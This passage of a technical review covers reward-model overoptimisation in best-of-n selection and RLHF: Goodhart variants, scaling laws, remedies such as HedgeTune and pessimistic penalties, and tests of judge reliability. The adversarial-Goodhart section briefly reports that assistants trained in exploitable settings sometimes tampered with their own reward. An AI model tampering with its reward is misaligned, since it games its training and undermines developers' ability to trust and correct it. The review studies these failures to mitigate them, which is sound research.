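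The extremal effect occurs when selection reaches answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Suppose longer answers were always better in that data. The proxy then learns to reward length, and strict selection returns answers far longer than any it was trained on, even though the extra length no longer helps. *Embedded Agency* notes that this effect is harder to anticipate, because the proxy may work well until its behaviour changes sharply.

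Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but selecting for length does not make an answer informative. In the gold curves, this would look much like regressional Goodhart.

The adversarial effect occurs when the model being optimised manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their laws might break down for stronger ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a later experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained assistants in a series of increasingly exploitable settings. The assistants sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward, although they had not been trained to do so.

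### Why normal noise cannot explain the fall

If the gold score and the noise are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, the expected gold score is the proxy score times Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)). This multiplier, which also shrinks noisy scores towards the mean in the worked model, is a positive constant, so noise of this kind slows the gains but cannot reverse them. Because the gold score fell in the experiment, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise was of a different kind or another effect caused the fall. They expect that extremal Goodhart accounts for most of β.

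Noise of another kind can make the gold score fall. Suppose that true quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and that the proxy measures it perfectly, except that one answer in 1,000 contains something, unrelated to quality, that adds 10 to its score. Best-of-100 then returns an answer with an average quality of 2.27. With best-of-1000 the average drops to 1.37, because the pool usually contains at least one answer with an inflated score, which is selected even though its quality is ordinary. With 10,000 candidates the average rises slightly to 1.50, because the pool then holds about ten such answers and the best of them is selected.

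Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out what happens as optimisation increases without limit. If the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls off slowly, the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from errors. Under somewhat stricter conditions on the tails, the average quality of the selected answers returns to that of the original model. If the tail is light and the error is independent of quality, average quality rises without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper bound. The error in the example above has a light tail, so quality does eventually climb again, but too late to help someone generating 1,000 answers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, similarly prove that whether excessive optimisation is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the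 error.

Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models were mostly close to normally distributed, which suggests light tails. However, they doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

That doubt matters more than the tails if the concern is that selection could do worse than no selection. If the error is independent of quality, whatever its distribution, a better answer is more likely to win than a worse one with the same error, so the winners cannot be worse on average than the original answers. The best-of-n law falls below zero for large enough d. If it holds that far out, the proxies must overrate bad answers more than good ones.

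### How much pressure a filter applies

A filter optimises against the cheap score less strictly than best-of-n does, because it does not have to return the answer with the highest one. To measure the difference, fix a pool of N candidates. Picking one of them at random reproduces the original model's distribution. Picking one at random from the K with the highest cheap scores gives each of those a probability of 1/K instead of 1/N, so for this pool the KL divergence is log(N/K). Over many pools, the divergence of the resulting answers can only be the same or smaller, because nobody records which pool an answer came from. (Aouad and colleagues use the same argument to show that choosing the best of s answers costs at most log s.)

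Keeping 10 of 100 candidates therefore gives a KL divergence of at most log 10, or 2.3 nats, compared with 3.6 for best-of-100. If no scores tie, the actual divergence is about 2.0 nats, the same as for best-of-20.

Suppose that one answer in 1,000 has a flaw, a phrase that always gets the highest cheap score. Best-of-100 by cheap score returns such an answer whenever the pool contains one, which is 9.5% of the time. If the cheap scorer instead shortlists ten of the 100 answers, a random member of the shortlist contains the phrase 1% of the time. Filtering N answers down to K can make any kind of answer at most N/K times as common, here ten times, however badly the cheap scorer overrates it.

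The second stage adds pressure on the reference score. The table shows how the balance shifts for 100 candidates.

| Shortlist size K | KL of a random shortlist member, at most | KL of best-of-K on its own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 3.6 |

The KL divergences in the two columns do not generally add up to the divergence of the whole procedure. But the total is limited, because the chance of returning a given kind of answer cannot exceed the chance that the pool contains one. Best-of-100 reaches that maximum for the answers it prefers, so no rule for choosing one answer out of 100 can produce a KL divergence above 3.6 nats.

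The optimisation pressure on the reference score depends on the filter as well as on K. It equals that of best-of-10 if the two scores are unrelated and best-of-100 if they are identical. With the worked model's correlation of 0.5, the winner's reference score is about as high as under best-of-50. A short shortlist is therefore weak protection for a reference scorer that is easily overoptimised, because a filter correlated with it has already selected partly for high reference scores.

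A longer shortlist shifts optimisation pressure from the first-stage score to the reference score. This usually helps because the reference scorer is normally the larger model, and larger proxies were more robust in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Adding candidates while the shortlist length K stays fixed increases the pressure on the first-stage score, and also on the reference score to the extent that the two agree.

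### Where the proxy's error lies

These limits cap how far selection can go but don't determine whether it goes in a bad direction. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example in which one set of options moves up to 0.280 nats from the original distribution and another moves only 0.013. The second set can still exploit the proxy more, because it moves straight towards the one output that the proxy overrates.

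Wahi also built a model small enough to calculate exactly. It has only five possible outputs and two proxies:

| Output | Share of answers | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates outputs d and e, which are rare. Proxy B overrates output a, which is worthless and the most common. Without selection, the average true value is 0.31.

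With best-of-n on proxy A, the true value follows the familiar pattern of rising and then falling. It reaches 0.68 at n = 8, because small pools often contain the good output c and seldom contain d or e. By n = 100 it has dropped to 0.29, below its starting point, and it approaches 0.10 as e becomes the usual selection. With proxy B the true value falls from the start, to 0.18 at n = 2 and 0.05 at n = 4, because almost every pool contains the output that the proxy overrates.

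A gentler method is not always safer either. Wahi also tested a restricted way of shifting the distribution, as a rough stand-in for changing a prompt. The gold score ended at a respectable 0.60 with proxy A, because the method could not put all the probability on e, but it fell to 0.04 with proxy B.

In this model, either proxy alone does badly with 100 candidates, but using proxy A to filter them for proxy B does much better. If proxy A shortlists 10 of the 100, the shortlist contains on average six copies of c, three or four of d, and half a copy of e. A random pick from the shortlist has a true value of 0.69, more than twice the 0.29 from taking proxy A's top choice. If proxy B picks from the shortlist instead, the true value rises to 0.90, because the filter has removed every copy of the output that proxy B overrates, and proxy B ranks the rest correctly.

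The same two scorers fail completely in the opposite order. Proxy B fills the shortlist with copies of a, so proxy A can only select a, which has a true value of 0. Five outputs are too few to show how often either case arises in practice, but they show that the order of the scorers can matter more than the quality of each, and that a first stage is especially dangerous when it overrates a common output.

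Errors in a proxy do harm only if they change how it ranks answers. Wahi points out that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly. Even errors that change the ranking let quality keep rising in the long run if they are light-tailed and independent. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate the problem in their survey when they call the eventual fall in quality a "structural guarantee" whenever the scoring system is flawed.

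### Similar curves without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that direct preference optimisation and related methods overoptimise even though they use no separate reward model and so have no explicit proxy score to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven strengths of KL penalty. In place of a gold score, they used the summaries' win rate against those in the dataset, as judged by GPT-4.

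Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. Models with loose limits on KL often did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter models showed signs of overoptimisation almost immediately. At 6.9 billion parameters, models trained with IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers, showed little or none.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. The results therefore support a rise followed by a fall more than they support either exact formula.

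Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score to gaps in the comparison data. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, and the data might contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. A model fits these data perfectly if it splits its probability equally between those two answers, but also if it always gives the third, which nobody has judged. Real comparisons cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, and training can shift a model towards the rest. Selection from a pool has the same weakness, because a scorer's ratings of unfamiliar answers may have little to do with its training data.

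A reward model that scores better on a test set can still be overoptimised. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes reward models that reason in writing before they judge. On validation tasks, these consistently beat models that give only a verdict, but the advantage shrank, and often reversed, when developers used the reward models to train a language model. The survey also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimisation, though each round helps less than the last.

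Gao and colleagues' formula suggests why retraining the reward model should help. If the model is retrained after each of k equal steps, and α and β stay the same, the formula restarts at each step, and the final gold score is higher by β × d × log k than it would be without retraining. They present this as a calculation under simplifying assumptions, not an experimental result.

### The gold scorer is also a model

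All of these gold scores come from models, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. Their design captures the mismatch between the proxy and the gold model, but not between the gold model and what people want. They add that reward models may be substantially correlated with each other.

One prompt in the paper's experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a 12-million-parameter proxy chose the correct answer, a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it chose an answer about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it chose a description of potholes as a structural weakness in roads. This had a gold score of 0.55, so a plot of gold scores would show the change from the correct answer to this wrong one as an improvement.

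A single riddle can't show how often this happens. But a proxy trained on the gold model's verdicts tends to share its errors, and these shared errors count as quality in the gold score. Gold scores therefore probably peak later and fall less than human approval would. The larger gold model that Aouad and colleagues used may make fewer such mistakes, but they also leave testing with human preferences to future work.

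## Case: selecting less aggressively when top scores are unreliable

Gao and colleagues' gold scores peaked and then fell, so a developer may get better answers by selecting less strictly than the available compute allows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies when such a peak exists and how to find it.

### When true value rises and then falls

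Khalaf and colleagues describe each answer by its proxy percentile u, the share of answers with lower proxy scores, as in the derivation of the KL formula. The distribution of the winner's percentile depends only on n, so the winner's average true value depends only on n and the curve that gives the average true value of answers at each percentile. If the curve rises all the way to the top percentile, more candidates always help. If it peaks earlier and then drops, adding candidates eventually lowers the winner's average true value.

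In their illustration, true value is proportional to u¹² × (1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1, which it reaches at about the 92nd percentile. Best-of-n then has an average true value of about

34 × n / ((n + 12) × (n + 13))

This is 0.19 for a single answer, 0.68 for n = 12 or 13, 0.27 for n = 100 and 0.03 for n = 1,000.

For best-of-n, this average has at most one turning point as n increases if the curve of true value against percentile also has at most one. The paper's main theorem states the same result for any bounded true value, which is too strong. Its proof applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with n. For example, suppose that answers between the 40th and 60th percentiles and between the 99.8th and 99.95th have a true value of 1, and that all others have a true value of 0. Best-of-n then averages 0.20 at n = 1, 0.02 at n = 10, 0.47 at n = 1,000 and 0.08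 at n = 5,000. A developer who stopped increasing n when quality dropped at n = 10 would miss the higher peak.

### Soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-n generates n answers and picks one at random, with probabilities that favour high scores. Answer i, with proxy score sᵢ, has probability

e^(λ × sᵢ) / (e^(λ × s₁) + … + e^(λ × sₙ))

With λ = 0, every answer has the same chance of being selected, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. If three answers score 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, the top one is selected 59% of the time with λ = 5 and 88% of the time with λ = 20.

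Best-of-Poisson instead generates one answer plus a random number of others, where that number follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and returns the highest-scoring answer. This is about as strict as best-of-n with the same average number of answers. With an average of ten answers, the winner's percentile averages 90.1, compared with 90.9 for best-of-10.

Best-of-Poisson is appealing mainly for theoretical reasons. For any given KL divergence from the original model, some distribution of answers has the highest possible average proxy score, but sampling from it directly is impractical. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that best-of-Poisson gets the same average score with at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence, if the scores are percentiles. But being close to optimal for the proxy doesn't prevent best-of-Poisson from overoptimising it when μ is too high.

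The simplest remedy is often a smaller n. In the illustration, best-of-12 reaches the peak and needs fewer answers than any soft version of best-of-100. A developer who already has 100 answers could score just a random 12 of them.

### How HedgeTune sets the strength

HedgeTune is the procedure that Khalaf and colleagues propose for choosing n, λ or μ:

1. Collect a set of answers that have both a proxy score and a true score.
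2. Convert the proxy scores to percentiles.
3. Find the strength at which a small increase would leave the average true value unchanged.

For best-of-n, with r(u) as the average true value at percentile u, step 3 means solving

∫ r(u) × (1 + n × log u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. For soft best-of-n, the procedure looks for the λ at which true value and percentile have zero covariance within a pool, on average, when each answer counts in proportion to its chance of selection. While the covariance is positive, stricter selection still helps.

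HedgeTune found the correct peak for best-of-n and best-of-Poisson in the illustration. Soft best-of-n was harder, because the theorem does not cover it and the calculation was numerically unstable. The equation also holds at a low point, so a developer should check the average on both sides of any solution.

The true scores are the main expense. Khalaf and colleagues suggest collecting them once, from an LLM judge or a reward model too expensive for routine use. HedgeTune then finds the best selection strength according to that scorer, so it inherits the scorer's biases. The labels also have to cover the top of the score range. Half of all best-of-100 winners come from above the 99.3rd percentile, but a random sample of 5,000 labelled answers would include only about 35 from that region. It would be more efficient to label a larger share of the high-scoring answers and weight them to correct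 for the oversampling.

### A proxy that is wrong only at the top

To test these methods, Khalaf and colleagues had a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model write 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. They treated a reward model's scores as the true values. The proxy gave the same scores except among the best 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of summaries, where they reversed it so that better summaries got lower scores. They measured how often the selected summary's true score was at least 10% higher than that of a random one.

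As n increased, this success rate rose and then fell for both best-of-n and best-of-Poisson. Even with only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n with the best λ did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n from roughly n = 50 on. A scorer can therefore be perfect on 95% of answers and still cause strict selection to pick worse ones, so the tail-calibration test in the next section checks the top scores separately.

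This error is fairly mild. The published formula gives the highest proxy score to the worst summary in the reversed group, and when that group is the top 5%, this summary is still better than about 95% of the pool. A proxy that gave top scores to bad answers would do more harm.

A second experiment used proxies with 44 million parameters, trained on a larger reward model's preferences. It included 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When ordinary best-of-n peaked and then declined, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ stayed at the peak. For proxies whose scores conflicted with the larger model's from the start, the best λ was 0, which amounts to ignoring the proxy.

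### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Softer selection relies less on all high scores, including the accurate ones. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead try to identify which answers have unreliable scores. They assume that a reward model is reliable on typical answers and unreliable on unusual ones, so they lower the scores of unusual answers. This is a form of pessimism, the principle of judging an uncertain option by a low estimate of its value.

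To detect unusual answers, they train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal state after its first ten layers. The training data are up to 5,000 answers that the generator, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote to GSM8K training questions, with no labels. The predictor learns to be accurate on answers like these and tends to make larger errors on others. The adjusted score is

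reward − λ × (prediction error)²

with both terms rescaled to comparable units. In the experiments, λ ranges from 0, which uses only the reward, to 1, which uses only the prediction error and so picks the most familiar answer.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best N and then at N = 512, the largest pool. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K questions. BigBench-Hard is a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

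| Benchmark | Reward only | Reward with penalty | Familiarity only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

Yu and colleagues report relative gains of 4.2% and 15.5% on GSM8K. The larger gain compares the penalised method at its best N with the reward model at N = 512. The difference is 9.6 percentage points when both methods use 512 answers, and 3.3 points when each uses its best N. On the two harder benchmarks, choosing the most familiar answer worked best, so using the reward score made selection worse.

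Part of the gain comes from formatting. The GSM8K prompt includes an instruction to put the final number after four hash signs. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in this format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first. The 1.7% on BigBench-Hard also suggests a formatting problem, because many of its tasks are multiple choice and guessing would do far better. A simple format check before scoring might have achieved some of this gain with very little compute.

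The choice of prediction target matters. When Yu and colleagues used the output of a random network as the target instead of the reward model's internal state, the penalty never raised peak accuracy above that of the reward model alone. Using larger predictors halved the average prediction error but made the selected answers slightly worse, probably because these predictors were also accurate on unusual answers.

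### The linear model behind the guarantee

Yu and colleagues also prove that pessimism beats best-of-n in a simple model. Each answer is a list of normally distributed features, some familiar and some not. Its true value is a weighted sum of the familiar features only. The reward model weights those features correctly but also gives arbitrary weights to the unfamiliar ones.

The reward is then the true value plus independent normal noise. Such noise cannot cause the fall in accuracy that the penalty is meant to prevent. Best-of-n achieves a constant fraction of the best possible result, and that fraction equals the correlation between reward and true value.

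With an ideal detector, the penalty is λ times the length of the answer's unfamiliar part. If λ is large enough to cancel the reward model's error, the expected shortfall from the best possible choice is at most λ times the average length of that part. This bound does not depend on N, while the best available true value keeps growing with N, so the share of that value that pessimistic selection achieves approaches 100%.

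Pessimistic selection needs a larger pool to beat best-of-n when there are more unfamiliar features. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the pool has 100 answers, so best-of-n returns a true value of 2.01. With one unfamiliar feature, the penalty exactly cancels the error in about half the answers, and pessimistic selection returns at least 2.2. With 100 unfamiliar features of equal variance and the same total error, the length of the unfamiliar part barely predicts the error, so the penalty mostly adds noise. Pessimistic selection then returns only about 1.85, and the guarantee applies only to astronomically large pools. Real reward models have thousands of features, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the proof is.

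### Training a sturdier scorer

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, change the reward model itself. An ordinary reward model multiplies its internal features by weights of either sign and adds them up. Theirs first converts the features into 1,024 factors that cannot be negative, then adds these up using weights that cannot be negative either:

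reward = θ₁ × Φ₁ + θ₂ × Φ₂ + … + θ₁₀₂₄ × Φ₁₀₂₄

Here θ measures how strongly each factor is present in an answer, and Φ is the factor's weight across all answers. Training treats both as uncertain by drawing them from probability distributions, and it penalises distributions that stray from a prior favouring small values. This is meant to make each answer activate only a few factors and to bring the weights of misleading factors, such as length, close to zero.

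With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 40,000 training comparisons, this raised accuracy on held-out comparisons from 68.8% to 74.2%. With a quarter of the training labels flipped, it raised accuracy from 66.0% to 71.8%. On a set of hard comparisons in which the worse answer is longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.488 to 0.123. But accuracy on that set rose only 2.7 points, from 33.6%, so the new model still scored the worse answer higher most of the time.

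Duan and colleagues tested best-of-n selection on 1,000 prompts with up to 405 answers per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 5 nats. In their published curves for the newer of two Gemma generators, the gold scores of the ordinary reward model's selections fell as n grew, while those of the non-negative model's selections stayed higher. The gold scorer was a larger reward model trained on data from the same collection as the proxies, so it may share some of their errors.

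Two human experts also compared 50 pairs of answers. They preferred a model trained with the new reward 51% of the time and its starting version 31%. The comparison did not include a model trained with an ordinary reward, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the new design.

### The three remedies as first-stage filters

Keeping a shortlist already makes selection by the first-stage scorer less strict. In Khalaf and colleagues' illustration, the highest-scoring of 100 answers has an average true value of 0.27, while an answer picked at random from the top ten averages 0.76. A perfect reference scorer would find an answer with a true value close to 1 among those ten. Problems return if the pool grows but the shortlist stays the same size. The top ten of 1,000 answers are all at about the 99th percentile or above, and even the best of them averages only 0.30.

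Randomising the shortlist can fix this without any more reference calls. The table compares three ways to choose ten answers from 1,000. One column uses the illustration, where the top scores are unreliable. The other uses the worked normal model with a good cheap scorer, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the reference score. In that model, getting reference scores for all 1,000 answers would give 3.24.

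| Shortlist | Unreliable top scores: best true value on the shortlist | Good cheap scorer: winner's reference score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten highest | 0.30 | 3.13 |
| Ten at random from the top 100 | 1.00 | 2.48 |
| Five highest, five at random from the next 95 | 0.99 | 3.05 |

Full randomisation sacrifices a lot of quality when the cheap scorer is good. It also cuts the chance that the favourite reaches the reference scorer from about 66% to 10%. The mixed shortlist gives nearly the same protection for a loss of 0.08 standard deviations, which makes it the better default. But it relies on the reference scorer to identify the good answers among the random five.

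If suspicion is unrelated to quality, removing suspicious answers barely lowers the best available score. Discarding the least familiar tenth of 1,000 answers would lower it from 3.24 to about 3.21. The detector needs extra passes through a network, which take about as much compute as the cheap scorer itself. If cheap scoring is a small share of the total compute, doubling it adds little.

Of the three remedies, a more robust scorer does the least harm when the original scorer was already good, because it does not deliberately discard anything. When Duan and colleagues applied their method to a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model, its accuracy on the RewardBench test set rose from 93.1% to 93.6%. Training took 1.3% longer for an 8-billion-parameter model and 7.7% longer for a 2-billion-parameter one. The method needs preference data and a new training run, whereas a developer can add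 the other two remedies to an existing scorer.

Yu and colleagues also combined their penalty with soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson on GSM8K, and found the combinations about as stable as the penalty alone.

### Unusual but excellent answers

Penalising unfamiliar answers can rule out the best answer, which may itself be unusual. An earlier method by Huang and colleagues keeps the distribution of selected answers close to the original model's. Yu and colleagues argue that this method rejects better answers that are only slightly unusual. Their own penalty is more selective because it uses the reward model's features, but it can also reject better answers for being unusual.

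The proof does not resolve the objection, because it assumes that unfamiliar features have no true value. If unfamiliarity were instead correlated with quality at 0.5, discarding the least familiar tenth of 1,000 answers would remove the best one about 65% of the time, and the average quality of the best available answer would fall from 3.24 to 2.93.

The experiments do not settle this either, because they count only correct answers. An ordinary correct solution to a math problem counts as much as an ingenious one, so favoring typical answers does little harm as long as the generator often succeeds. For a research idea or a short story, finding something better than the typical answer may be the whole reason for generating many candidates. The penalty is also risky on problems the generator usually gets wrong, because the typical answer to those is a mistake.

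A two-stage system can avoid much of this risk by sending suspicious answers to the reference scorer instead of discarding them. For example, it could fill eight of ten places by penalised score and reserve two for the flagged answers with the highest unpenalised scores. In the worked model with 100 candidates and a correlation of 0.5, reserving these places lowers the result by only about 0.05 standard deviations, even if the flagged answers are never chosen. Their reference scores would also show how often the penalty is wrong about high-scoring answers, provided the same unusual features do not distort the reference scores too.

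## Testing whether a scorer can pick the best candidate

Developers often check a scorer by correlating its scores with trusted reference scores over a whole test set. But selection compares only answers to the same prompt, so a scorer can have a high overall correlation and still choose badly.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the difference on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from large Llama models, and GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data.

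To measure selection itself, Landesberg used the recovery rate, which is the share of the possible gain over random choice that a judge achieves:

recovery = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best picks − random picks)

Each term is an average reference score. GPT-5's recovery was only 21.0%. It picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% expected from random choice.

### Agreement between prompts and within them

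An invented example shows how this can happen. A judge scores three answers to an easy question and three to a hard one.

| Question | Reference scores | Judge's scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 |
| Hard | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |

The overall correlation is 0.86, because both sets of scores are high for the easy question and low for the hard one. Within each question, the correlation is −1, so the judge picks the worst answer both times and its recovery is −100%.

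The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the two kinds of agreement:

overall r = √(B₁ × B₂) × r between prompts + √(W₁ × W₂) × r within prompts

B₁ and B₂ are the shares of variance in the judge's and the reference scores that come from differences between prompts, and W₁ and W₂ are the shares from differences within them. In Landesberg's data, B₁ was 74% and B₂ was 81%. The within-prompt correlation was 0.27, and the published figures imply a between-prompt correlation of about 0.53:

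0.77 × 0.53 + 0.22 × 0.27 ≈ 0.41 + 0.06 = 0.47

Only 0.06 of GPT-5's 0.47 overall correlation comes from telling apart answers to the same prompt. If GPT-5 had given all four answers to each prompt the average of their scores, its overall correlation would have risen slightly, to about 0.48, and its recovery would have fallen to zero.

In the worked normal model, the gain from selection is proportional to the scorer's within-prompt correlation, so recovery equals that correlation. Landesberg's results for five judges on 500 prompts are close to this.

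| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The rule is only approximate. In a pilot with 24 prompts and four answers per prompt from a single generator, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 but recovery was 2.2%. With so few prompts, chance could explain much of the gap.

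Recalibrating the scores without changing their order does not help pick the best candidate. This recalibration raised the five judges' overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged.

Test results also depend on which answers are included. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer for each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and its recovery to 67.2%. Excluding ties, GPT-5 ordered 98.2% of pairs correctly when one answer was deliberately bad, compared with 67.6% when neither was. These easy pairs make a final judge look better than it is, but they may be the pairs that matter for a filter if real pools contain such answers.

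### Ties and pairwise judging

GPT-5 used only about 20 scores, and 66.5% of pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied. In a sample of 500 prompts, two or more answers shared the top score 99% of the time, so the pick was often random. Averaging five scores per answer cut these ties to 29% and raised the share of correct picks from 48.4% to 51.4%.

Asking GPT-5 which of two answers was better helped much more in one test. On 7,000 pairs, its recovery rose from 21.1% with separate scores to 61.2% with direct comparison. When GPT-5 had given both answers the same score but one was better according to the reference, it picked that one 78.5% of the time in direct comparison.

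The advantage disappeared when Landesberg had judges compare all six pairs among four answers. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery fell from 26.2% with separate scores to 12.3% with comparisons, and GPT-5's fell from 79.8% to 68.6%. The comparisons also used at least twice as many tokens. I would not generalise from these tests, because they covered only 100 and 40 prompts and GPT-5's 79.8% is so far from its 21.0% on the main data.

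Comparing every pair is a poor fit for the first stage because 100 candidates require 4,950 comparisons, while a shortlist of ten requires only 45.

### Measuring the top of the ranking

Within-prompt correlation covers the whole ranking, while best-of-n with a large n depends mostly on the top. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, propose a test of tail calibration, meaning how the highest scores relate to true quality. Their measure, tail excess, is

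tail excess = average true value of the top-scoring answers − average true value of all answers

Both averages are for the same prompts, and the top group might be the highest-scoring 1% of answers. A negative result means the top-scoring answers are worse on average than random ones. Only the order of the scores matters, so rescaling them doesn't change the result.

To isolate the scorer's effect, Gui and colleagues kept the answers fixed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems and 1,319 GSM8K problems, and four reward models scored the same answers. From a pool of M answers, the expected accuracy of best-of-n can be calculated exactly:

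accuracy = Σ c_j × C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(M, n)

Here c_j is the share of correct answers at rank j, counting from the lowest score, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that the answer at rank j is the highest-scoring of n random draws. With four answers and n = 2, the highest-scoring answer is selected with probability 1/2, the second-highest with probability 1/3, and the third-highest with probability 1/6.

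None of the reward models showed a statistically clear decline in accuracy as n grew when they received both the question and the answer. The Tulu-3 8B reward model clearly failed when Gui and colleagues gave it only the answers to the competition problems. They then ran two controls that kept the normal chat format, one replacing the question with a placeholder and the other pairing each answer with a different problem's question.

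| Input to the Tulu reward model | Rank accuracy | Tail excess, top 1% | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question and answer | 0.741 | +5.4 points | 64 | 0.5 points |
| Answer alone | 0.581 | −3.1 points | 4 | 6.0 points |
| Placeholder and answer | 0.698 | +4.9 points | 96 | 0.8 points |
| Wrong question and answer | 0.613 | +2.3 points | 16 | 1.0 points |

Only the 6.0-point loss is statistically clear. The placeholder also hides the question, so missing information alone cannot explain the failure. The answer-only test also changed the format by presenting the answer as if the user had written it. Gui and colleagues think this change may be an important cause, but they did not test it separately.

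A second reward model, Skywork Qwen3-4B, had a rank accuracy of 0.812 with the question and 0.792 with the placeholder. The drop was small probably because a worked solution reveals enough of the problem for much of the scoring. Giving the model the wrong question lowered its rank accuracy much further, to 0.639.

### What "whether or where" means

Testing a scorer involves asking whether adding candidates eventually makes selection worse and, if so, at what number of candidates the decline begins. Kwa and colleagues found that if the scorer's errors are independent of quality, the answer to the first question depends on the tail of the error distribution. Quality keeps rising with normal errors, but the gain eventually disappears with heavy-tailed ones. Gui and colleagues add an intermediate case, Laplace errors, whose tails fall off exponentially. With these errors, the average quality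 of the selected answer levels off if quality has an upper bound.

Correlation affects where the decline begins. In simulations with one heavy-tailed error distribution, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the best n from 12 to 32 and reduced the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations.

If a scorer's errors are larger for bad candidates, its selections can be worse than random even when the errors are normally distributed, because the worst candidates get the most erratic scores. One simulated scorer of this kind had a rank accuracy of 0.83, but its selections got worse as the number of candidates, n, increased beyond 32.

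Testing a scorer on pools of one size cannot rule out that its picks get worse with larger pools. Suppose a scorer misjudges only the 0.1% of answers it ranks highest. Best-of-32 selects one of these about 3% of the time, while best-of-1000 does so 63% of the time. Testing with 32 answers per prompt would give little warning of this problem.

Gui and colleagues also tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, using public data with 32 answers per prompt. Of the 65 combinations of model and task, six had a negative tail excess among the top four answers, all on Python programming problems. The best n for these six was 1 or 2. The high-scoring wrong programs were longer than other wrong programs and more likely to include documentation, so polish may have raised their scores.

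Ordinary rank accuracy would also have caught these failures, since it was between 0.39 and 0.54 in all six cases, where 0.5 is chance. Tail excess was not clearly better than rank accuracy at predicting where limiting n would help. The simulations show why a tail test could be necessary, but it was not necessary for any of these real reward models.

The result also depends on which model wrote the answers. The Eurus-7B reward model had a tail excess of +13.0 points on programs by Llama-3-8B and −12.7 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. A developer therefore needs to repeat the test after changing the generator.

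### Benchmark accuracy as a guide

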